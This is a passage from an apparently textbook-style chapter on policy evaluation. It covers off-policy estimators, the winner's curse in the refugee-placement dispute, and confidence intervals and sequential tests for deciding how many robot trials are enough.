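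The new policy from the earlier example grips a cup by the handle if there is one (90% success) and by the rim otherwise (60%). Its value was 0.75 when half the cups had handles. Suppose the old policy tried the handle on one in ten of the cups that had one. Out of 1,000 held-out attempts, about 500 are on cups without handles, where both policies grip the rim, so the weight is 1 and about 300 attempts succeed. On the other 500 cups, the old policy gripped the handle about 50 times. These attempts get a weight of 10, so their 45 successes count as 450. The remaining 450 attempts get a weight of 0. The estimate is (300 + 450)/1,000 = 0.75, which matches the true value, but more than half of it comes from 50 attempts. Its standard error is 0.065, compared with 0.014 for 1,000 attempts by the new policy.

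If the old policy had never tried the handle, the same formula would return about 0.30, because every cup with a handle would get a weight of 0. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which keeps the estimate within the range of the rewards but adds a small bias. That variant would return 0.60. Neither estimate shows that the log lacks some of the new policy's actions, so the evaluator has to check for this separately.

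The doubly robust estimator, also called augmented IPW or AIPW, starts from a model's predictions and uses the weights only to correct them:

Ĵ_DR = (1/n) × Σᵢ { Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) Q̂(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ × [rᵢ − Q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)] }.

Q̂ is an estimate of Q fitted to other data. Suppose it is right about the rim but predicts that handle grips always succeed. The predictions alone give 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80. The 50 logged handle grips succeeded 45 times, so their prediction errors sum to −5. Multiplying by the weight of 10 and dividing by 1,000 gives a correction of −0.05, which brings the estimate back to 0.75. The standard error falls from 0.065 to 0.025, even though Q̂ is wrong about the handle, because the weights now multiply small prediction errors instead of whole rewards.

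When the probabilities are known, the estimate is unbiased for any Q̂ that comes from separate data, and a bad Q̂ only adds noise. The estimate is called "doubly robust" because, with enough data, it is also right if the probabilities are wrong but Q̂ is correct.

That second protection is useful because many logs do not record probabilities, so the evaluator has to estimate them. In *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, Li (2026) tested how this affects accuracy for policies that treat a fixed share of a population. IPW was off by more than 10% in about 6% of the test conditions with exact probabilities, and in 37% to 63% with estimated ones, depending on the estimation method. The doubly robust estimator's errors hardly changed. Li's simulated logging policy was hard to reconstruct, so these figures are probably pessimistic for simpler real logging policies.

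### One policy or a way of making policies

Holding out data leaves less for training, so an engineer who trains on 80% of the data and scores the policy on the other 20% will often retrain on all of it before deployment. The retrained policy is probably better because it has seen more data, but the held-out score measures the earlier policy, which nobody is going to use.

Another approach is to rotate which data is held out. The engineer divides the data into, say, five folds, trains a policy on four of them, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has been used once for scoring. Every record contributes to the score, but the process produces five policies, perhaps quite different ones. The average score estimates how well the learning procedure does with four-fifths of the data. That may be exactly what a company needs if it will rerun the procedure every month, but a hospital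 that must approve one particular dosing rule needs the value of that rule.

Cross-fitting is the related practice of fitting the outcome model Q̂ on some folds and using its predictions only on the others, so that the model is not fitted to the records it will correct. Cross-fitting the outcome model alone did not remove the winner's curse in Li's tests, although people sometimes treat it as a cure. The tested policies treated the people with the highest predicted benefit and were trained on the same data used to evaluate them. In eight settings where the true effects were known, the ordinary doubly robust estimate was too high by 6% to 39% of the policy's true value. Cross-fitting only the outcome model, without changing the policy, made the error 16% to 36% larger.

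Suppose a person who had a one-in-two chance of treatment was treated, so that the weight is 2, and did one unit better through luck. That luck also helped to put this person among those the policy treats. An outcome model fitted without this person's record predicts none of the luck, so the correction term adds 2 × 1 = 2 units to the total. A model fitted to the record may absorb half the luck, which then adds 0.5 through the prediction and 2 × 0.5 through the correction, or 1.5 in all. Fitting the model to the same data was hiding part of the bias that came from choosing the policy on that data.

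Retraining the policy in every fold cut the error by 58% to 92%, measured against the true value of the policies trained in those folds. Li also measured the error against the policy trained on all the data, which the ordinary estimate was meant to evaluate, and it was still 89% and 69% smaller on the two main datasets with known effects. Three datasets from real randomised trials showed no upward bias worth removing. Seven of the eight settings share one set of personal characteristics and differ only in the simulated outcomes, so they provide less evidence than eight independent settings would.

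### A second model fitted to the held-out data

IPW discards most of the log when there are many actions, and the doubly robust correction then rests on few records too. Dropping the correction leaves

Ĵ_MB = (1/n) × Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) Q̂(xᵢ, a),

which is model-based evaluation in its one-step form. If Q̂ is the model that the policy was optimised against, the score suffers from the winner's curse in the ordinary way. The natural repair is to fit a new Q̂ on held-out data. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that this is not enough, even with four separate samples: one to fit a model for choosing, one to optimise the policy, one to fit a model for scoring and one to average over.

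The expected error of the score is the average of Q̂(x, a) − Q(x, a) over the actions the policy takes. Splitting the data makes the random part of this difference independent of the policy, so it averages out, but any systematic part remains. With the 20 grips there is no systematic part, because the model is just the observed success rate of each grip, which is unbiased. Once a policy chooses by context, the model has to generalise from some contexts to others, and it will usually be systematically wrong somewhere.

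#### A straight line fitted to a curve with a cliff

Bastani and colleagues' example of a wrong model form has a single continuous treatment t between 0 and 1, such as a dose. The outcome rises in a straight line from 0 to a peak of 1 at t₀ = 0.9, then falls in a straight line back to 0 at t = 1. The data come from a perfect experiment in which the doses are uniformly random, nothing is noisy and the number of records is unlimited. The analyst fits a line through the origin, βt. The least-squares slope is

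β = E[t × f(t)] / E[t²] = (1 + t₀)/2 = 0.95.

The line rises with dose, so the policy picks the largest dose, t = 1. The predicted outcome there is 0.95, but the true outcome is 0. The prediction looks plausible because the best possible outcome is 1, at a dose of 0.9. The line's mean squared error on the data is (1 − t₀)(3 + t₀)/12, or 0.0325.

An analyst who fits a line to each half of these data gets the same line twice, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the error. The gripper policy in the earlier example went wrong because it used forces outside the 2 to 6 newtons it was trained on. Here the data cover the entire range, and a tenth of them lie on the falling stretch. The line still misses the fall because the other nine-tenths have more influence on the fit.

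An error of 0.0325 means that the line accounts for about 61% of the variation in outcomes, so a careful analyst might question the model. Moving the peak to t₀ = 0.99 raises that share to 96%. The line then predicts 0.995 at the chosen dose, and its error there is still the full predicted amount. Bastani and colleagues concede that real outcomes rarely collapse after a tiny change in treatment. They needed the sudden drop because the example has one dimension, and they argue that data with many personal characteristics leave far more room for small regions of large error.

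Comparing the line's predictions with actual outcomes reveals the problem. For a policy that draws doses between 0.98 and 1, the line predicts an average outcome of 0.94. One record in fifty has a dose in that range, and the average outcome in those records is 0.10.

#### A penalty that invents a difference between two cities

The other example is closer to practice, because the model has the right form. There are two locations, A and B. Each person has one characteristic x, which follows a standard normal distribution. The outcome is bx plus random noise wherever the person lives, so placement makes no difference and every policy is worth 0 on average. In the historical data, people were assigned at random, nearly all of them to B.

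The analyst's model has one coefficient for x and another for x among people at B. Almost everyone in the data is at B, so the two variables are nearly identical, and only the sum of their coefficients, b, is well determined. To keep the coefficients stable, the analyst uses ridge regression, which penalizes their squares. The penalty is smallest when b is split evenly between them, so the fitted model predicts bx for a person at B but only bx/2 for the same person at A.

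The policy therefore sends everyone with a positive x to B and everyone with a negative x to A, where the model halves their disadvantage. The predictions for people with a negative x are too high by b|x|/2, and the average over the whole population is

(b/2) × E[|x| when x < 0, otherwise 0] = b / (2√(2π)) ≈ 0.2b.

The whole gain is false, but it is stable. With b = 1, a history in which 99% of people went to B, and a penalty of 0.1, the two coefficients are 0.50 and 0.45. Refitting on a fresh 10,000 records moves them by only about 0.01, and the predicted gain is 0.18 every time. The model's mean squared error on held-out records is only 0.005 above the unavoidable noise. An analyst who checked accuracy, refitted on new samples and scored with a separately trained model would find nothing wrong.

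Bastani and colleagues prove that as the data grow, the prediction error can shrink to zero while the false gain stays above a fixed fraction of b. Their construction keeps the data on location A thin by making A rarer as the sample grows. With a fixed share of people at A and a shrinking penalty, the false gain would eventually disappear. For b = 1 and 95% confidence, the proof guarantees a false gain only with about 20 million records or more, although the arithmetic above shows the same effect with 10,000.

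IPW on 10,000 held-out records is correct on average here because it uses the observed outcomes of the few people at A. But each of those people has a weight of 100, so the standard error is 0.10. A typical result would be 0 ± 0.20, which does not exclude the model's 0.18. Bastani and colleagues use the term "medium data" for this situation, in which there are enough records to fit a model that passes every standard check but too few for an unbiased estimate that could contradict it.

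### Policies chosen so that held-out data can score them

The gap between a model's score and a held-out score also appears in real experiments. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, used a trial in which an American pharmacy chain sent patients one of 22 text messages encouraging flu vaccination, or no message. They trained a model on 474,667 patients and kept 203,429 for testing. The model predicted that giving each patient the message with the best predicted result would raise the vaccination rate by 20%. IPW on the test patients estimated the rise at 3.5%, which was not statistically significant.

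The trial had assigned the messages at random, so the policy's choice matched the message a test patient had received in only about 4.5% of cases, or about 9,000 people. A 3.5% relative rise from the overall vaccination rate of 25.6% is 0.9 percentage points. If the 23 options were equally likely, the standard error would be about 0.5 points. The 200,000 test patients were therefore too few to confirm the gain.

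Bastani and colleagues' remedy is to change the policy. Their method, inference-aware policy optimisation, searches for policies with a good trade-off between the predicted gain and the predicted z-score, which is the gain divided by its standard error. IPW estimates the improvement over the old policy as

(1/n) × Σᵢ rᵢ × (wᵢ − 1),

so a record on which the two policies give the same probability has a weight of 1 and adds no noise. The method moves a person's probabilities away from the old policy where the model predicts a large and fairly certain benefit, and leaves them nearly alone elsewhere. The resulting policies are partly random. In return for a higher z-score they give up some expected gain.

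In the vaccination data, a policy of this kind had about the same estimated gain, 3.5%, and this time it was significant at the 95% level. About half the patients still got one fixed message. A more cautious policy, which randomised the message for every patient, reached the 99% level with half the gain. The paper scored a range of policies on the test patients and describes these two by their results there, so the significance levels are probably somewhat overstated. It recommends choosing one policy before looking at the test outcomes.

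The method can use the test patients' characteristics, such as age and past vaccinations, to choose the policy. Bastani and colleagues prove that IPW stays unbiased as long as the policy depends only on the training data and those characteristics, not on the test patients' treatments or outcomes. Using the characteristics matters when places are limited, because a planner must know who has arrived before assigning anybody. The model's own predictions for the new policies were still far too high, and the gains could be trusted only because the test data confirmed them.

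### The refugee-placement dispute

Agencies that resettle refugees in the United States decide which city each family goes to. This is a one-step problem in which the context includes the person's age, education and nationality, the action is the location, and the reward is 1 if the person has a job after 90 days. In 2018 Kirk Bansak, Jens Hainmueller and colleagues proposed in *Science* using an algorithm to choose the locations. They fitted a separate model for each location using gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. An optimiser then assigned families to maximise predicted employment without exceeding any location's capacity.

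The researchers trained the models on earlier refugee arrivals and tested them on later ones. But the test compared the employment the models predicted under the new placements with the employment observed under the old ones. When a family was assigned to a city where it had never lived, the same models that chose the city also predicted the family's employment there. Apolitical, a publication for civil servants, reported that the new placements were projected to put 41% more refugees in work in the United States and 73% more in Switzerland.

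#### A simulation in which nothing could help

Bastani and colleagues treat this as one case of a common practice. They searched ten years of *Management Science*, a leading journal in the field, for papers that estimate a model from data, optimise a decision with it and report the improvement in the abstract. A language model cut 875 search results to 111, and the researchers read those in full and kept 55. Of these, 53 scored their policies with a model, and 35 of them used the same model that had produced the policy. Twenty-five defended the result by citing the model's accuracy and 19 by citing its stability. Only nine reported a confidence interval for the improvement, and none of those intervals accounted for the optimisation. The survey covers only one journal and does not show how many of the reported gains were wrong.

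To see how large a false gain could be, Bastani and colleagues built an artificial refugee population that imitates the published American statistics, with 43 locations. A person's chance of finding work was half a personal component plus half a component for the location:

P(job) = ½ × (personal effect) + ½ × (location effect).

Some people find work more easily than others, and some cities are better places to find it, but a better city raises everyone's chances by the same amount. When every city is full, moving a strong candidate to a better one pushes somebody else out. The expected number of jobs is the same under every assignment, so the true gain of any algorithm is zero.

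The team trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, optimised the placement of 1,000 new ones, and repeated this 250 times. The reported gains from the 2018 method were around 60%. The reason is similar to the one in the example of the 20 grips. The training data contain about 770 people per location on average, and fewer in small cities, so the predictions are noisy. Each refugee has 43 predictions, one per location, and the optimiser favours the high ones.

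Two other types of model gave smaller false gains, though Bastani and colleagues warn that the order of the three changes with the details of the simulation. They also tried a check that another team, working on a different resettlement agency's software, had used to support its own reported gains. The check refits the model on many random resamples of the training data and scores the same placement with each refitted model. This reduced the false gain for the gradient-boosted trees but left it large, and did not reduce it at all for a penalised logistic regression. IPW estimates were right on average but varied too much to be useful. If the locations were of equal size, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would happen to have lived where the algorithm would have sent them, and an employment rate based on 23 people has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

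These results show that the 2018 paper's method can estimate a large gain when there is none, on data of about the same size and kind as the real data. They don't show whether it did so on the real data, where some cities may well suit some people better. Bastani and colleagues say that the simulation does not prove the real policies ineffective.

In their 2025 paper, Bastani and colleagues had already run a similar simulation with adjustable benefits from good matching. The model predicted huge gains whether the benefits were absent, small or medium. On 9,455 held-out refugees, IPW showed no significant gain where none existed. In the "small" version, a person's chance of a job varied between locations with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. In that version, the ordinary optimised placement was not significantly better than the old one, but inference-aware placements with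 similar gains were. Failing to find a significant gain in data of this size is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

#### The reply on real data

The 2018 team responded in May 2026 with *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026). They went back to records from one of the largest American resettlement agencies and scored the placements with observed outcomes. They argue that case officers had placed refugees without family ties more or less at random with respect to their job prospects, which supplies the probabilities that IPW needs. They trained the models on earlier data and gave the algorithm the evaluation group's characteristics but not its outcomes.

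They used the version of IPW that divides by the sum of the weights, the doubly robust estimator, and a doubly robust variant called "AIPW-local". In its weights, AIPW-local replaces the overall probability of placement in a city with the share of people who actually went there among those the algorithm would send there.

One set of analyses uses the same data, models and placements as the 2018 paper, where 33.7% of the refugees had found work. The other uses all of the agency's 2016 placements, with an employment rate of 34.2%, and a newer type of model. Small locations have low placement probabilities and therefore large weights, so some analyses treat them as one location and distribute the people assigned to it among them at random. For the 2016 data, Bansak and colleagues also tested an "online" algorithm, which places families as they arrive. The table gives the estimated gains in percentage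 points, with 95% intervals. The placement probabilities come from the historical counts.

| Data and placement rule | Model's own score | IPW | Doubly robust | AIPW-local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 paper's data and models | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 10.8 (1.1 to 20.6) |
| The same, small locations pooled | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) | 14.7 (5.1 to 24.3) |
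| 2016 data | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) | 8.6 (2.4 to 14.8) |
| The same, small locations pooled | 7.8 | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) | 10.1 (2.7 to 17.5) |
| 2016 data, online | 6.8 | 8.9 (−2.1 to 20.0) | 11.3 (2.5 to 20.2) | 8.0 (1.0 to 15.0) |
| The same, small locations pooled | 6.5 | 10.3 (0.3 to 20.3) | 14.5 (6.2 to 22.9) | 12.4 (5.0 to 19.8) |

Four more analyses estimate the probabilities from the refugees' characteristics. Across all ten analyses, six of the 30 intervals contain zero, four for IPW and two for the ordinary doubly robust estimator. All 30 point estimates are positive, and the model's own score is below the doubly robust estimate in seven of the ten analyses. In the critics' simulation the model's score was far above the truth, but these analyses show no similar gap. This is evidence against the idea that the 2018 gain was an artefact.

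It is weaker evidence for the size of the gain. For the original placements, the model estimates a gain of 13.2 points, a 39% improvement on the old employment rate. The doubly robust estimate is 9.6 points, a 28% improvement, with an interval that runs from a small loss to a gain of 23.6 points. Bansak and colleagues write that the original results "were not driven by winner's curse bias". The point estimates are consistent with this, but the interval also allows for the model's estimate being too high by its full 13 points. The ten analyses are not independent evidence, because they reuse the same people and the two evaluation periods overlap.

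The AIPW-local results are the most favourable, as none of the intervals contains zero. These intervals may be somewhat too narrow, because their formula treats the weights as known in advance, although the weights depend on how many people happened to match in the evaluation data. All the intervals are large-sample approximations, so they have no finite-sample guarantee, and they describe the particular group of refugees in the data, so they do not cover later arrivals.

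Every column of the table, including the model's own score, rests on two assumptions. The first is that officers did not use information about job prospects that is missing from the records. The second is that one refugee's chance of a job does not depend on where the others go. If the algorithm sent many people with the same skills to one city, they might compete for the same jobs, and none of these methods would reveal it. The critics' simulation also makes the second assumption.

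Bansak and colleagues point to regularisation as the reason the model's score could be about right on the real data and so wrong in the simulation. Their models pull uncertain predictions towards the average, so they may have understated how much better some cities are for some people. Picking overestimated matches raises the score, while shrinking the differences between cities lowers it. In the example of the two cities, a penalty instead created a difference that was not there. Both effects are possible, and the analyst cannot tell from the model alone which is larger. The newer models in the reply are Bayesian and, like Smith and Winkler's correction, give the right average after selection if the prior is about right. Here, held-out outcomes tested that condition.

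The two sides are now fairly close on method. Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the 2018 team before publishing it, and in a note in their paper, they credit the team with having since established the gains by methods that do not depend on the model. Bansak and colleagues describe the reweighted estimates as the more robust ones.

A randomised trial could settle more than either paper. The Immigration Policy Lab (2018), the research group behind the algorithm, announced that Switzerland would test it on asylum seekers and follow them for several years. Apolitical described a plan for the algorithm to place about 1,000 people, with a control group distributed under the existing random quotas. *IPL Algorithm for Refugee Integration* (2023), an entry by the watchdog organisation AlgorithmWatch, still described the test as under way in its March 2024 update. It quoted a Swiss minister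 on the increase in employment that ETH Zurich predicted, but gave no measured result.

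## Running the policy in the deployment environment: how many trials are enough

Old records are a poor guide to a policy that often chooses different actions from those recorded, as the wide intervals in the refugee study showed. Running the policy itself avoids this problem because every trial contains the policy's own actions and the real dynamics. The average return is then an unbiased estimate of J(π, M*), provided that the trials start from the situations the policy will meet in use. The other methods of estimating a policy's value are attempts to get close to this answer with less effort. Real trials take people's time, so the evaluator needs to know how many are enough.

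### Planning the trials

The evaluator should settle five things before the first trial:

1. Write down the distribution of starting situations as a rule that somebody else could follow. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, did this for a robot that puts a carrot on a plate. The carrot started at one of three spots with equal probability. With probability 0.2 the researchers also added two distracting objects, which they picked at random from a list and placed at random.
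2. Draw each trial's situation from that rule. To compare policies, run all of them from each situation, in random order, with an operator who does not know which one is running. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend overlaying a reference photograph on the camera image so that the operator can reset the scene accurately.
3. Fix the measure of success, including the time limit and the treatment of interrupted trials. The protocol in *Rho* (2026) counts a trial as a failure if the policy's behaviour interrupts it, but repeats a trial that an unrelated camera or hardware fault has spoiled.
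4. Choose the type of interval and the confidence level.
5. Fix the number of trials, or choose a method that allows early stopping.

The measure of success can decide which policy wins. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) compared four publicly available robot policies that moved objects from one bin to another. Three performed similarly, and each came first on a different measure. Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 placed the most objects within 30 seconds, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 had the best throughput relative to a human operator, and a smaller model called ACT was the most likely to beat the human's time on a single object. An evaluator who picks the measure after seeing the results could make any of the three the winner.

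### Three intervals for the same fifty trials

Suppose the policy succeeds in 35 of 50 trials, a rate of 0.70.

**Hoeffding's interval** requires independent trials and returns within known limits, here 0 and 1. Its half-width is √(ln 40 / 100) = 0.19, so it runs from 0.51 to 0.89. The interval is just as wide when the returns hardly vary, because the half-width depends only on the number of trials.

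**The exact binomial interval**, or Clopper–Pearson interval, requires independent trials that either succeed or fail, with the same probability of success in each. For 35 successes in 50 trials, the lower limit of the 95% interval is 0.55, the success rate at which the probability of 35 or more successes is 2.5%. The upper limit is 0.82, the rate at which the probability of 35 or fewer successes is 2.5%. For 20 successes in 20 trials, where the textbook formula gave 1.00 ± 0.00, the exact interval runs from 0.83 to 1. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager point out in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2024) that several popular alternatives, including the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals, do not guarantee their stated confidence level.

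An evaluator who only needs to know whether a policy is good enough can put the whole 5% chance of error on the lower bound. For 35 successes in 50 trials, this raises the bound from 0.55 to 0.58. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) uses such a bound for a robot that pours ice into a sink. The robot succeeded in 38 of 50 trials in a new setting, which gave a 95% lower bound of 0.641, enough to meet a requirement of 60%. The paper's method adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. This makes the bound as tight as possible, but two analysts with the same data can get slightly different answers.

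**A betting interval** requires only what Hoeffding's does. Pick a candidate value m and imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets on each trial at odds that would be fair if the policy's value were m. A trial with return r multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λ(r − m),

where the gambler chooses λ before the trial, within limits that keep the wealth from going negative. If the policy's value really is m, the average multiplier is 1, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. Otherwise a gambler who quit on reaching 20 would leave a fair game with more than 1 unit on average. The evaluator rules out every m against which the gambler has reached 20, and the remaining values form a 95% interval. Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas developed this approach in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020).

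With success-or-failure trials, the gambler can base each bet on the results so far. After s successes in t trials, let q = (s + 1)/(t + 2). The next trial multiplies the gambler's wealth by q/m if it succeeds and by (1 − q)/(1 − m) if it fails. For 35 successes in 50 trials, in any order, this gives an interval of 0.48 to 0.87. This is wider than the exact binomial interval because its guarantee covers every possible stopping point at once.

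The table gives the 95% intervals for an observed success rate of 0.70.

| Successes / trials | Hoeffding | Exact binomial | Betting, valid at any stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 / 20 | 0.40 to 1.00 | 0.46 to 0.88 | 0.37 to 0.92 |
| 35 / 50 | 0.51 to 0.89 | 0.55 to 0.82 | 0.48 to 0.87 |
| 70 / 100 | 0.56 to 0.84 | 0.60 to 0.79 | 0.54 to 0.83 |
| 518 / 740 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.67 to 0.73 | 0.64 to 0.76 |

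Betting is most useful when returns are not simply 0 or 1. Suppose the evaluator gives partial credit and all 50 trials score 0.70. Hoeffding's interval is still 0.51 to 0.89. Now suppose two gamblers always stake half the maximum, one betting that the value is above m and the other that it is below. Each must reach 40 instead of 20 to rule out m, because they share the 5% chance of error. Their bets narrow the interval to 0.61 to 0.74. In *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) proved that the width of betting intervals matches the theoretical minimum up to a constant factor and a logarithmic term.

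### How many trials a question needs

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires

n = ln 40 / (2 × 0.05²) = 738 trials.

An error of 0.10 takes 185 trials, and halving the error quadruples the number. The exact binomial interval needs about 400 trials for an error of 0.05 when the success rate is near one half, and fewer when it is near 0 or 1. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot policies, runs 10 episodes per task, which gives an error of roughly ± 0.30 for a success rate near one half. The paper therefore treats single-task results as coarse indicators and recommends at least 100 episodes for drawing conclusions about one task.

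Comparing two policies takes more trials, because both scores are uncertain. To detect a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ in 80% of experiments, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each policy needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

trials. For 0.70 and 0.80 this is 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 trials per policy.

Badithela and colleagues note that researchers typically compare robot policies on only 20 to 30 real trials. Arkhangelskiy reviewed 13 recent papers on robot policies and found that they usually ran 10 to 20 trials per condition and that none gave confidence intervals. With 30 trials per policy, a standard test would detect the difference between success rates of 0.70 and 0.80 only about 15% of the time, and the worse policy would do at least as well as the better one in more than a fifth of experiments. Thirty trials are enough to tell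 a success rate of one third from two thirds. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands and their evaluation, the TRI team warns in its study of large behaviour models that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise". The team ran 50 real trials per task for each policy, still too few to reliably detect a gap of 0.10 on one task.

Running both policies from the same starting situations can reduce the number of trials needed to compare them. If the better policy succeeds wherever the worse one does, and also in another 10% of situations, about 75 trials per policy are enough instead of 290. If the starting situation has no effect on success, this saves no trials, and the saving for real robots is somewhere between these two cases.

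Another way to save trials is to repeat the tasks whose results vary most. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of robots controlled by OpenAI's GPT-6, did this with a benchmark of 42 tasks. Its 111 episodes gave a more stable overall score than the 126 needed to run every task three times. Repeating a task did not give it extra weight in the average.

An evaluator who tests several policies and reports the best one faces the winner's curse again, even with real trials. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager divide the permitted error probability by the number of policies. With ten policies and 50 trials each, this increases the half-width of Hoeffding's interval from 0.19 to 0.24. Alternatively, the evaluator can score the winner on fresh trials alone.

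### Stopping at a good moment

The ordinary intervals assume that the results did not influence the number of trials. Suppose a policy's true success rate is 0.70. An evaluator runs ten trials, stops if at least eight succeed, and otherwise runs ten more and reports the success rate over all twenty. The reported rate is 0.73 on average. It is too high because further trials dilute an unlucky start, but the evaluator stops after a lucky one.

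Intervals fail in the same way. Each textbook 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, but an evaluator who looks repeatedly is more likely to find at least one that misses. With ten equally spaced looks, the probability is about 19%. If the looks continue indefinitely, it approaches 100%, because the interval shrinks slightly faster than the largest fluctuations of the average.

A researcher can raise the risk of a false alarm without any bad intent, by running 30 trials of each policy, seeing a promising but inconclusive difference, adding 20 more and testing again. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues simulated this kind of repeated testing with Barnard's test, a standard test for comparing two success rates. When they applied it after each new trial, the false-alarm rate was higher than the test's nominal rate.

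### Tests designed for early stopping

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues built a sequential test called STEP, which lets an evaluator check the results after every pair of trials. The evaluator first sets a maximum number of trials per policy, say 100, and an overall false-alarm risk, say 5%. Before the robot moves, a program goes through the planned trials in order. For each one, it calculates how likely every possible pair of success counts would be if the two policies were equally good, using a range of shared success rates. It then marks as many pairs as possible as grounds for stopping, while keeping the total false-alarm risk so far within a limit that rises evenly from 0.05% after the first trial to 5% after the hundredth. During testing, the operator only has to look up the current counts.

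In one experiment, two versions of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 28 and 46 of 50 trials. With STEP, the first 19 trials of each were enough to identify the second as better. Raising the maximum from 50 to 500 trials increased the number needed to 23, so a high maximum adds few trials when the gap is large. Across three simulated tasks, STEP took a total of 392 trials per policy, up to 32% fewer than two older sequential methods, which took 554 and 578.

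Small differences still took many trials to detect. In the carrot task, one policy succeeded 68% of the time with few distracting objects and 59% with more of them, and no method could tell the two rates apart after 100 trials each. The researchers estimate that if these were the true rates, the test would need to allow up to about 500 trials. An inconclusive test does not show that the two rates are equal.

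STEP handles only success and failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, presented at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems, extended sequential testing to any score between 0 and 1. Their method, N-SCORE, applies the betting idea to the difference between two policies. The evidence X starts at 1, and after each pair of trials

X becomes X × [1 + ξ(r_new − r_old)],

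where r_new and r_old are the scores of the two policies and ξ is a stake between 0 and 1. The evaluator declares the new policy better as soon as X reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% risk. N-SCORE adjusts the stake after each pair, using only the earlier results.

With a fixed stake of 0.5, each pair multiplies X by 1.5 if only the new policy succeeds, by 0.5 if only the old one does, and by 1 if their scores are equal. Eight wins without a loss bring X to 25.6, which is above the 20 needed to end the test. With one loss, the new policy needs ten wins. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the average multiplier is at most 1, so X has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

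The guarantee therefore limits how often a policy that is no better gets declared better. One theorem in the paper states that a declared improvement has at most a 5% chance of being false, but this does not follow from the proof. If a lab tests mostly useless ideas, far more than 5% of its declared improvements may be false.

To measure the savings, Snyder and colleagues replayed results from the TRI study, which compared a policy pretrained on many tasks with policies trained on one task each. They used five real tasks with 50 trials per policy and five simulated tasks with 200. The table gives the total number of trials each method needed, including all of a task's trials when the method reached no decision.

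| Method | Score | Real trials | Simulated trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials | Either | 500 | 2,000 |
| STEP | Success or failure | 376 | 1,280 |
| N-SCORE | Success or failure | 388 | 1,488 |
| N-SCORE | Partial credit | 286 | 598 |
| Test based on Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's intervals | Partial credit | 260 | 604 |

Most of the extra saving came from partial credit, which the TRI team had awarded for completing six to eight stages of each task. N-SCORE had no clear advantage over the older betting test here, but it did better on other data. On artificial data with continuous scores, it took 207 trials on average, and the older test took 247. With scores from the robot benchmark RoboArena, it separated all four policies, while the older test left two undecided after 641 trials each.

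Partial credit also means comparing policies by how far they get on average rather than how often they succeed. In an experiment by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, a robot had to flip a pancake and then serve it. One policy flipped the pancake in all 23 trials but completed the task in only 4. A rubric would give this policy a respectable score, but whether that score is useful depends on whether flipping the pancake has any value without serving it.

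A test that stops early also leaves few trials for estimating how good either policy is. After 19 trials, the evaluator may know that the new towel-folding policy is better, but the confidence interval for its success rate is still wide. That interval should be a betting interval, because an ordinary one doesn't account for early stopping.

### Repeated trials in one scene

All these methods assume that the trials are independent, but researchers often repeat a few scenes many times. In the towel experiment, for example, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues used five starting arrangements ten times each.

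Suppose a policy always succeeds in 70% of the scenes it will meet and always fails in the rest. An evaluator picks five scenes at random, runs the policy ten times in each and treats the results as 50 independent trials. There is a 17% chance that the policy succeeds in all five scenes, which gives 50 successes out of 50 and an exact 95% binomial interval of 0.93 to 1. There is a 16% chance that it succeeds in two or fewer, which puts the whole interval below 0.55. The 95% interval therefore misses the true rate about a third of the time. The experiment contains only five independent observations, and running more trials in the same scenes would not add any.

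Reusing the same scenes is fine for deciding which of two policies does better on those scenes. To estimate performance on new scenes, the evaluator should draw a new scene for each trial or treat the scene as the unit of analysis. *Rho* uses 60 blocks, each with one starting state and one trial per policy. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) reports 420 trials, with five policies each run three times on 28 layouts, and computes its intervals by resampling the layouts.

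The right unit to count depends on what the trials have in common. For a claim about unfamiliar objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* advises counting objects instead of trials. In Arkhangelskiy's study, each episode contains many placements with the same initial clutter, so the intervals are computed by resampling whole episodes. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) describes simulated factory robots that carry out one job after another without a reset. A mistake in one job can affect the next, so the unit is the whole run. Sequential tests must use the same unit, because a test that counts ten placements from one episode as ten independent trials will stop too soon.

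### Scenes that are easier than deployment

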